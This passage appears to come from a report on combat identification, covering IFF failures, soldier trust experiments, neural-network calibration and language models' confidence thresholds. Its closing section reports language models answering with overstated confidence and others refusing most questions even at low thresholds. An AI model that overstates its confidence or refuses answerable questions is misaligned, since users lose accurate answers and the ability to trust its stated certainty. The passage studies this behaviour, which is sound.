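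Procedure and command probably deserve the larger share of the blame, mainly because the crew had recorded the fault and could have acted on it. A crew that knows its IFF is unreliable can require a second source of identification before firing, or have a controller confirm the position of every friendly aircraft. The software corrections were still necessary, since a crew under attack will sometimes forget these checks. But the corrections remove only the faults that engineers have found. Routinely reporting failures and checking the display against known friendly aircraft also helps crews deal with faults that engineers haven't found yet.

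### Losses in 2026

On the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), described the cause as under investigation.

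On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The phrase does not identify a cause, because the Pentagon announced the same weekend that it would use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The full investigation is still under way, and Central Command has not said what part, if any, IFF played in either incident.

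## What soldiers do with a stated reliability: the combat identification experiments

Investigators concluded that Patriot crews trusted their system too much, but couldn't measure by how much. Experimenters can measure this because they know how often an aid is right and who every target is. Many of these experiments simulate an infantry version of IFF. Bryant (2009) describes such a system in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of three years' work at Defence R&D Canada, the country's military research agency. An interrogator on the rifle sends a laser query, and a working transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Anyone who doesn't reply is "unknown", and could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

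### What "unknown" means

Suppose a soldier uses an identification device on 100 enemies, who never reply, and 100 friends, with no civilians present. If 90 per cent of the friends' transponders reply, the device shows "unknown" for 100 enemies and 10 friends, so an unknown person has a 91 per cent chance of being hostile. If only 60 per cent reply, 40 friends are also unknown and the chance is 71 per cent. A soldier ordered to fire only with at least 90 per cent confidence could act on "unknown" alone in the first case, but would need more evidence in the second.

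A single reliability figure doesn't settle which case applies, because "80 per cent reliable" has at least three possible meanings, and each describes a different device.

| What the 80 per cent refers to | Friends who answer | Chance that an unknown is hostile, if half are enemies | The same device, if one in ten is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly transponders that answer | 80% | 83% | 36% |
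| Unknowns who are hostile | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| All people identified correctly, counting unknowns as enemies | 60% | 71% | 22% |

As the last column shows, a soldier who learned on a training range that unknowns are usually enemies would be wrong about most of them on a patrol among friendly troops.

### The shooter's own threshold

A soldier also looks at the uniform, the weapon and the way a person moves. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates two things that affect the result. Sensitivity is how well the shooter tells enemies from friends. Response bias is how much evidence the shooter wants before firing, so it works as a personal cut-off. Both come from the hit rate (the share of enemies shot at) and the false alarm rate (the share of friends shot at, which is the human counterpart of the false hostile rate):

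sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The value of c is positive when the shooter is reluctant to fire and negative when the shooter fires readily.

The shooter's best bias follows from the same rule as Ralston's cut-off for the software's identification labels. The shooter should fire when the likelihood ratio of what they see exceeds β\*, the odds that the target is a friend multiplied by (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of missing an enemy). The corresponding bias is c\* = ln β\* ÷ d′.

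The odds are those after the device has given its reading. If half the people are enemies and both errors are equally bad, β\* is 1 without a device. After "unknown" from a device that 90 per cent of friends answer, β\* falls to 0.1, so the soldier should fire unless the person's appearance is at least ten times as probable for a friend as for an enemy. If only 60 per cent answer, β\* is 0.4, and the soldier should hold fire if the appearance favours "friend" by at least 2.5 to one. If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as missing an enemy, the two values rise to 0.9 and 3.6. With the poorer device, the soldier should then fire only if the appearance favours "enemy" by at least 3.6 to one.

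The next table shows results for a hypothetical shooter who, by eye alone, would fire at 84 per cent of enemies and 16 per cent of friends. The example assumes that firing at a friend and failing to fire at an enemy are equally bad, and that the shooter never fires at anyone who replies.

| Device | Best bias c\* after "unknown" | Enemies shot at | Friends shot at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% | 16% |
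| 60 per cent of friends answer | −0.46 | 93% | 12% |
| 90 per cent of friends answer | −1.15 | 98% | 6% |

Bryant's colleagues at the University of Toronto used this arithmetic to measure reliance. A shooter who ignores the device has the same bias after "unknown" as with no device. One whose bias shifts from 0 to −0.46 with the poorer device gives its reading the right weight. A smaller shift is under-reliance and a larger one is over-reliance. This is a better measure than asking people whether they trust the device, or counting how often they agree with it, because they would often have reached the same answer unaided.

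One weakness of the measure is that it assumes participants accept the penalties the experimenter has set. Someone who hates shooting a friendly soldier, even a simulated one, will seem to under-rely on "unknown". Bias also changes for reasons unrelated to the device. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. A written briefing about a general threat made them more likely to report hostile contacts, but it didn't significantly improve their detection of real ones, and false alarms rose slightly. Experimenters therefore need to hold participants' expectations constant when they compare devices.

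*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests an account from earlier research in which people shift their cut-off to favour the aid's answer on each trial, but by less than they should. Psychologists call this a "sluggish" cut-off.

### Following a wrong aid and rejecting a right one

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma. The students had to decide whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Reliability here means the aid's overall detection accuracy. The students did not have to tell friend from enemy.

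Dzindolet and colleagues distinguish misuse (relying too much on an aid) from disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common at every level of reliability, with a probability of 0.27 against 0.13 for disuse. The students evidently didn't become much more sceptical of an aid that was wrong on four slides in ten.

But the more common fault need not cause more mistakes. Suppose the two figures are error rates on the slides where the aid was wrong and where it was right, and that they apply to every aid. With the 90 per cent aid, misuse would then cause errors on 2.7 per cent of all slides and disuse on 11.7 per cent, because the aid was so seldom wrong. With the 60 per cent aid, the shares would be 10.8 and 7.8 per cent. Telling people to be more sceptical would probably help users of the 60 per cent aid but might harm users of the 90 per cent aid.

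A live-fire trial, reported in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, came closer to the soldier's task. Twelve US military police fired M16 rifles fitted with an identification aid that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable, while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to varying degrees. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, and the two effects interacted. Neither significantly affected how many threats they missed. This makes sense for a device that can only confirm friends, although with twelve people a modest effect on missed threats could easily have gone undetected. The aid also added no practical delay to their shots, which matters because soldiers would probably stop using a device that slowed them down.

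### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands directly tested the effect of disclosing an aid's reliability in an experiment published in 2009, which Bryant's summary also covers. Twenty-four participants shot at simulated targets with and without an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half the participants how reliable the aid was and left the other half to work it out.

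The people who knew the reliability figure adjusted their bias more appropriately when the reliability changed, while those who didn't know it had difficulty estimating it. This is the best evidence that a stated reliability can improve a shooter's threshold, and it goes against the idea that people ignore such numbers. Bryant goes further, writing that disclosure "led to appropriate trust in, and reliance on, the system". But a shift in the right direction is a weaker result than reaching the best threshold, and people who adjust their thresholds too little would still shift in the right direction.

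People's trust in the aid's readings correlated with both their beliefs about its reliability and their reliance on it, but those beliefs and reliance were not highly correlated with each other. Bryant takes this to mean that trust acts as an intermediary between the two. If so, correcting a soldier's estimate of the aid's reliability may not change when the soldier fires unless the soldier's trust also changes. However, with one pair of values from each of 24 people, a correlation below about 0.4 would not be statistically significant, so a moderate link between belief and reliance could have gone undetected.

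A second Toronto experiment varied how people activated the aid and what form its feedback took. These features affected trust but generally not reliance, so a trust questionnaire could show a change when the soldier's decisions to fire hadn't changed.

Disclosure had a less welcome effect in Hollands's work on rifle sights that pick out targets automatically. People who had been told about the aid's bias became more likely to identify targets in line with that bias, Hollands told Motherboard for *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. An aid that reports too many targets makes each report weaker evidence, so an informed user should normally discount its reports, but these users seem to have treated the warning as guidance. They still detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased.

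### Putting the reliability on the display

Soldiers may not remember a reliability figure from a briefing, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tried showing it next to each identification. Bryant calls the displayed figure "feedback reliability", which suggests the chance that a particular reading is correct. That meaning is the most useful to a shooter, but the figure has to change whenever the mix of people being identified changes. Participants' sensitivity improved when the reliability appeared as a graphic that degraded as the aid became less reliable. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the graphic was part of the identification symbol than when it was a separate symbol, which a shooter with only a moment to decide may never look at.

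Other work is less encouraging about display design. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the format of an aid's cues, hoping that people would combine them better with their own judgement. They found no effect of format on how much people depended on the aid. The two results are compatible if the extra information about reliability and its position helped people in Toronto more than the particular graphic did.

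Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested something closer to a classifier score. They recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure wearing camouflage that blended a friendly and an enemy pattern walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. A box always surrounded the figure. In some blocks the soldier also saw a threat estimate from 0 ("100% friendly") to 100 ("100% Enemy"), shown as either a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate fluctuated ten times a second and became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

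There was little evidence that the estimate changed the overall error rate. Soldiers misidentified 48 per cent of figures in the most ambiguous camouflage, and 27 per cent even when the uniform was entirely one pattern or the other.

The estimate did seem to affect their caution. With only the box, soldiers were warier of "enemy" than of "friendly" when the uniform was clear. For figures that started nearby, they were wrong in 10 per cent of their "enemy" decisions and 34 per cent of their "friendly" ones. For figures that started far away, the rates were 18 and 38 per cent. Adding the ten dots raised the error rate among "enemy" decisions about distant figures from 18 to 33 per cent, and the difference between the two kinds of decision nearly disappeared. In other words, the precision of the soldiers' "enemy" decisions fell from 82 to 67 per cent. (For the bar, the paper gives 39 per cent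 with an interval that does not contain it, so the dots are the safer comparison.)

Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the estimate when the target was hard to see. That is plausible, since an aid is most useful when the soldier can't see well. But the uncertainty ranges for 18 and 33 per cent overlap, and a programming error delayed responses to distant figures by about a second. The researchers had also turned the task into a game to speed it up, which cut the average response time from 15.7 seconds in their previous study to 3.3. Soldiers with more time to look might have remained cautious.

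The experiment also does not show whether the soldiers used the number well, because nobody gave them a threshold such as 95 per cent and the paper does not report how often figures with a given estimate were enemies. The display rounded estimates to the nearest ten per cent, so an estimate of 95 filled all ten dots, as 100 did. A soldier ordered to fire only at 95 per cent or above would therefore have seen an estimate that just met the threshold displayed as certainty.

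### When the evidence changes

In all these experiments, any reliability figure people received was true. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009) examines the effect of making the evidence itself less dependable. Bryant and Smith had 30 people, mostly from their own agency and local universities, shoot at simulated soldiers who differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. Each block had ten friends and ten enemies. In eight of the ten blocks, two friends or two enemies had one feature that normally belonged to the other side, such as a friend carrying an AK-47.

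Participants remained equally good at telling friends from enemies, but they changed their thresholds for firing. They became slightly readier to fire when some enemies looked partly like friends, and much more reluctant when some friends looked partly like enemies. The second shift is safer, but it let more enemies through. It was also unnecessary in principle, because every altered figure still had three correct features out of four, so a shooter who counted features could have kept the old threshold and made no errors. Under time pressure, people probably relied on one or two features and became wary after being misled by them.

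Bryant's project summary from July 2009 states that odd-looking friends led to more false alarms, but in the full report that November, the false alarm rate did not change significantly. The full report is the better source because it contains the complete analysis. However, every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have influenced some comparisons.

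*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) comes closest among these military experiments to testing a device that fails unnoticed. Blue-force tracking shows friendly positions on a handheld map. In the first experiment, 24 people shot fewer friends and more enemies with either the map or a rifle-mounted interrogator than with no aid. In the second, another 24 people used a map that was sometimes ten seconds out of date. The delay significantly increased shots at friends whether or not the researchers had warned participants about it, and participants showed a strong bias towards firing.

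A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so a friend would often appear where the map showed nobody. The participants seem to have treated that as a sign of an enemy even when they knew the map was delayed. This is an important limit on disclosure, because a shooter who knows that the map is ten seconds old still has to work out where each friend has gone while a target is in view, whereas one who knows that 71 per cent of unknowns are hostile can apply that figure to the next unknown.

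### A stated figure that is no longer true

Stating a device's reliability can do harm if the reliability later changes. Suppose the hypothetical shooter from the earlier table is told that 90 per cent of friends answer, but damp or flat batteries have reduced the true figure to 60 per cent. The shooter uses the bias of −1.15 that suits the better device. They still fire at 98 per cent of enemies, but they also fire at 22 per cent of friends, compared with 16 per cent if they had no device. The people in Toronto who had adjusted best to the stated figure would be the most exposed to this error.

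None of these experiments gave people a figure, let it become false and then measured when they fired. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does test whether people notice such a change. It reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people checked an aid's judgements about scratches on smartphone screens. Participants first learned how an aid with 75 or 90 per cent accuracy behaved, usually over 60 training trials. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was lower, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants were to press a "Failure" button when they judged that it had declined.

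The chances below come from the curves that Tan and colleagues fitted, worked out for a typical participant whose aid started at 90 per cent.

| Trials completed | Has reported a failure: no decline | Has reported a failure: 5-point decline | Has reported a failure: 10-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 40 | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 100 | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Participants had good reason to hesitate before reporting a decline in the early trials. An aid with 90 per cent accuracy makes two errors in 20 trials on average, and one with 80 per cent makes four, but the better aid will make four or more about 13 per cent of the time by chance. With an aid that started at 75 per cent, participants reported small declines more readily, but a typical participant also had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a failure by the end when the aid's reliability had not changed. Tan and colleagues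 suggest that high initial reliability leads people to dismiss early errors as random. A high stated figure might have the same effect, though they did not test this.

*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024) also examines how people perceive changes in reliability, using a simulated robot that sorted objects in virtual reality. Neither task involved weapons, and both differ from combat in ways that probably make changes easier to notice. Tan's participants knew that the aid might get worse, had a button for reporting it and could inspect every screen themselves. A soldier may meet far fewer than 100 people on a patrol and may never learn who some of them were.

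Bryant tried to move the Canadian research out of the laboratory and considered using a multinational exercise in Florida in July 2008. The exercise offered no direct way to measure the relevant decisions, and the forward air controllers, who make many of them, were helping to run it instead of taking part. The agency cancelled the field study. Organisers of most exercises are reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment, and would be especially reluctant if it secretly degraded the soldiers' equipment.

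Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance, so that users can see scattered errors as a trend. For the rifle device, members of a patrol could easily collect part of that record by interrogating one another's helmets before setting out and during halts. They could then replace the figure given in the briefing with the share of helmets that responded.

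## Neural-network confidence when the data change

A patrol can check an identification device by counting the helmets that respond, because the device has a single reliability figure. A neural network instead gives each input its own score, and a change in the inputs can make all the scores misleading at once. Machine-learning researchers have measured this effect with photographs, text and online advertisements. None of the experiments below used military sensors, so the combat examples are illustrations.

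### How training pushes scores up

Softmax exponentiates the raw outputs of a network's last layer, called logits, and scales the results to add up to one. If an image gets a logit of 4 for "hostile" and 1 for "friendly", the score for "hostile" is e^4/(e^4 + e^1), or 0.953. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the network doubled both, it would still predict "hostile", but the difference would grow from 3 to 6 and the score would rise to 0.9975.

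Training can encourage this kind of inflation. The usual training loss is −ln(score of the correct label), averaged over the training images. If "hostile" is correct, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. If "hostile" is wrong, doubling them raises the loss from 3.05 to 6.00. Errors on the training images would therefore discourage inflation, but a large network can learn to classify nearly all of those images correctly, and then larger logits lower the average training loss. The network still makes errors on new images. If it misclassifies one new image in five, doubling the logits raises the average loss on new images from 0.65 to 1.20.

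In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the loss on test images got worse while the share of wrong labels fell from 29 to 27 per cent, so the extra training made the probabilities less reliable even as it improved the labels. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal weights small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these features cause overconfidence.

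### Correcting scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax step. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a validation set of labelled cases kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers the highest score without changing which label receives it.

With two labels, dividing the logits by T replaces the odds with their T-th root. Suppose every case in a validation set has a score of 0.94, or odds of 16 to 1, but the winning label is right only 80 per cent of the time. If s is the score after scaling, the average loss is

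−0.8 × ln(s) − 0.2 × ln(1 − s).

This is lowest when 0.8/s = 0.2/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Since 4 is the square root of 16, the best temperature is 2.

Scaling with the same temperature turns a raw score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, into odds of about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81 per cent. To meet a 95 per cent threshold after scaling, an object needs raw odds of 19², or 361 to 1, so the cut-off on the raw score should be 0.997.

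Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on image and text classifiers. The table shows some of their results in percentage points of expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy.

| Test | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet with 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, LeNet with 5 layers | 4.85 | 2.02 |
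| CIFAR-10 photographs (10 categories), ResNet with 110 layers | 4.60 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet photographs (1,000 categories), ResNet with 152 layers | 5.48 | 1.86 |
| Newsgroup articles in 20 categories | 8.02 | 4.11 |
| Reuters articles in 8 categories | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Correcting the scores with one adjustable number removed most of the calibration error from the deep image networks. It helped less on the newsgroup articles and not at all on the Reuters articles, where the scores were already well calibrated. More flexible corrections sometimes increased the error. One that could mix the logits of all 100 CIFAR-100 categories had about 10,000 adjustable numbers and only 5,000 validation images to fit them. It raised the ResNet's calibration error from 16.53 to 25.49 points.

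These results depend on the validation and test cases coming from the same source, an assumption Guo and colleagues state.

### Images corrupted in steps

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, examined how reliable networks' confidence scores are when the data change. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. They compared uncorrected networks with several alternatives, including ensembles, which average the scores of networks trained from different random starting points, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images.

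At the mildest level of corruption, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. As the corruption increased, accuracy and calibration got worse with every method, and the calibration error of the temperature-scaled networks rose significantly. The table summarises expected calibration error over all the corrupted versions of each dataset. It also covers a network that predicts advertisement clicks, for which the researchers randomly replaced a growing share of the input categories.

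| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, uncorrected | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
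| Advertisements, temperature | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Advertisements, ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On photographs, a temperature fitted on clean images was still better than no correction. But in a quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests, it left an average gap of at least 18 percentage points between score and accuracy, and on the advertisements it made calibration worse. Neither problem was visible in the clean results.

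The temperature fails because it corrects only for how inflated the scores were on the validation set. In the two-label example, cases with raw odds of 16 to 1 were right 80 per cent of the time, which gave a temperature of 2. If cases with the same raw odds are right only 60 per cent of the time in fog, the correct temperature is about 6.8. With the old temperature, an object with raw odds of 361 to 1 still gets a corrected score of 0.95, but its chance of being hostile is now about 70 per cent. Fog may also lower the raw scores, so that fewer objects reach the cut-off, but those that do reach it no longer meet the order.

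Ensembles' confidence scores stayed the most reliable overall on photographs. Separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar images but disagree on strange ones, where averaging their outputs lowers the confidence score. Five networks gave most of the benefit and needed about five times the computation of one. But the ensembles were no better calibrated than a single network on the advertisements.

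In a harder test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes, much as a combat identification system might meet aircraft types that were absent from its training data. Even the best method was right in less than 65 per cent of the cases it scored 0.9 or more.

### What pretraining has changed

Doubling the number of filters in two of the networks did not make them more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. But newer models differ in more than size, because developers often pretrain them on very large collections of images or text before adapting them to a task. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 2017 and 2019 findings using newer families of image models. They also compared the models after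 temperature scaling, because a general tendency towards high or low scores can hide other differences.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) summarises this and related work. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, tend to be better calibrated on familiar data than the convolutional networks that Guo and colleagues tested. Larger models and larger pretraining collections also tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. The calibration of older convolutional designs has not improved with time. Dogah trained ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10, and their uncorrected calibration errors were 3.4 to 4.3 percentage points, close to the 4.6 points reported in 2017.

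Language models often lose some of their pretrained calibration in later training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured a similar change in four families of open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on people's preferences between answers, the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher on average, while their accuracy hardly changed. Most of this increase was a general inflation of the scores. After temperature scaling, the calibration errors before and after preference training differed by at most 0.015.

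Recalibration still did not transfer reliably to new data. Moon showed each model its own answer to a short factual question, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "true" as a score. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, a 75 per cent threshold let through answers to 29 per cent of the questions, and fewer than 75 per cent of those answers were right. A correction fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. An engineer with labels from only one set could not have known which error to expect.

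Pretraining has improved initial calibration, and the 2017 figures are a poor guide to a current model's scores. Those scores still need to be checked on data from the place where the model will be used.

Dogah's own experiments concern a different weakness. Temperature scaling normally treats the majority's label as certain, even though people may disagree about it. Using photographs with about 51 human labels each and pairs of sentences with 100 each, Dogah fitted temperatures both to single labels and to the full spread of opinions. The temperatures fitted to the full spread were about 1.3 times as high for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentence pairs.

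This could matter wherever analysts decide after the event what a sensor saw. If they split 60 to 40 on an object and only the label "hostile" is recorded, a network calibrated on such labels will appear more certain than the analysts were. With two labels, raising the temperature by a factor of 2.2 would lower a score of 0.95 to 0.79. But the share of analysts who call an object hostile is not the same as the chance that it is hostile, because most of them may be wrong about its true identity.

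### Errors hidden at the top of the scale

Expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the cases, so a serious fault in a small group barely affects it. Suppose 2 per cent of objects score above 0.95 for "hostile", with a mean score of 0.97, but only 80 per cent of them are hostile. Their contribution to the error is

0.02 × (0.97 − 0.80) = 0.0034.

If scores below 95 per cent were perfectly calibrated, the total calibration error would be 0.34 percentage points, almost equal to the 0.33 that Guo and colleagues reported as their best temperature-scaled result for CIFAR-10. Yet one in five objects scoring 95 per cent or more is friendly, and these are the only objects anyone would engage under a 95 per cent order.

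Binning can hide even more miscalibration, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal bins, so the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose half the objects in that bin score 0.94 and are all hostile, while the other half score 0.99 and are hostile 93 per cent of the time. The average score and the hostile share are both 0.965, so the measured gap is zero. But a cut-off of 0.95 selects only the second half, in which 93 per cent are hostile rather than the required 95 per cent.

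Fitting a temperature may not correct the highest scores, because it rescales every case by the same number. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 cases and two labels. In 900 cases the higher logit exceeds the other by 2, and the classifier is right 82 per cent of the time. In the other 100 the gap is 6, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. The best temperature is about 1.5, which gives the large group a score of 0.79, slightly too low, and the small group a score of 0.98, much too high. The small group would therefore pass a 95 per cent threshold even though 10 per cent of its predictions are wrong.

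Other measures relate more directly to the decision. Maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Ovadia and colleagues also plot accuracy against a confidence threshold, leaving out every case that scores below it. Moon uses a net score for language models at a single threshold. At 95 per cent, a correct declaration earns one point, a wrong one loses 19, and holding back earns nothing, which matches the 19-to-1 weighting given by the cost rule.

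The next table compares two invented classifiers, each tested on 10,000 objects of which 200 score above 0.95. Classifier A has the fault described above and is otherwise perfect. Classifier B is wrong by 5 percentage points everywhere below 0.95 but accurate above it.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.003 | 0.049 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.17 | 0.05 |
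| Share hostile among objects scored above 0.95 | 80% | 97% |
| Net score per object at a 95 per cent threshold | −0.06 | +0.008 |

A buyer who compared expected calibration errors would choose classifier A, although it does more harm than a system that never declares anything hostile. The other three measures all favour B. Maximum calibration error is the least dependable of these three, because the largest gap between confidence and accuracy might lie around 0.3, where it would not affect an order that sets a 95 per cent threshold, or in a bin with only a few cases.

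The share above the cut-off is the easiest figure to explain to a commander, but it does not reflect how many hostile objects the system misses. The net score partly reflects this, because it rises when the system makes more declarations that are right at least 95 per cent of the time. But it applies to only one threshold, so a buyer who expects the order to change should calculate it at each level the commander might choose.

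### A stated threshold for language models

A user can write the confidence threshold into a language model's instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and telling it the scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0.

To see why this penalty matches the threshold, let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering has an expected score of

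p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is a slip, since that would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

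Researchers use three versions of the rule, shown here for a threshold of 95 per cent. They differ only in scale and starting point, so they reward the same decisions.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −19 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Smaller units | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |

The proposal addresses a problem with ordinary tests, which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so a guess never scores less than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors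 because it often declined to answer. Developers who choose models by accuracy will tend to keep the ones that guess.

A scoring rule can reward caution, but it doesn't make the model's confidence accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states this limitation explicitly. Suppose a rule calls for an answer only when confidence is above 95 per cent. A model that reports 97 per cent confidence but is right 80 per cent of the time will answer and lose points on average, even though it is following the rule as well as it can.

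### Whether models follow it

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. All four abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a 50 per cent threshold. For the last column, each model also answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

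| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the consistency check helped further. But without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. A negative score also means that the answers were less accurate than the threshold required, so a user who asked for 90 per cent confidence got answers that were right less than 90 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, and SimpleQA is a hard test, but the result shows that a model can adjust its caution in the right direction and still miss the threshold.

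The models can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was only 10 per cent.

Moon's own study tests whether smaller open models respond to the threshold at all. It covers 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of training, as well as some larger models. Each received the rule at several thresholds, with or without an extra line telling it to reply "with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

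| Model | 50% | 75% | 90% | 50%, extra line | 75%, extra line | 90%, extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The extra line had a very large effect on abstention, but the threshold had almost none. With the extra line, the models abstained 92 per cent of the time at a 90 per cent threshold and nearly as often at a 50 per cent threshold. A tester who tried only the 90 per cent threshold might wrongly conclude that the models were following a strict instruction. Without the extra line, the 12 versions abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, when they should have abstained more. On average, about one question in seven produced an inconsistent pattern, such as a model declining to answer at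 one threshold and then answering at a higher one.

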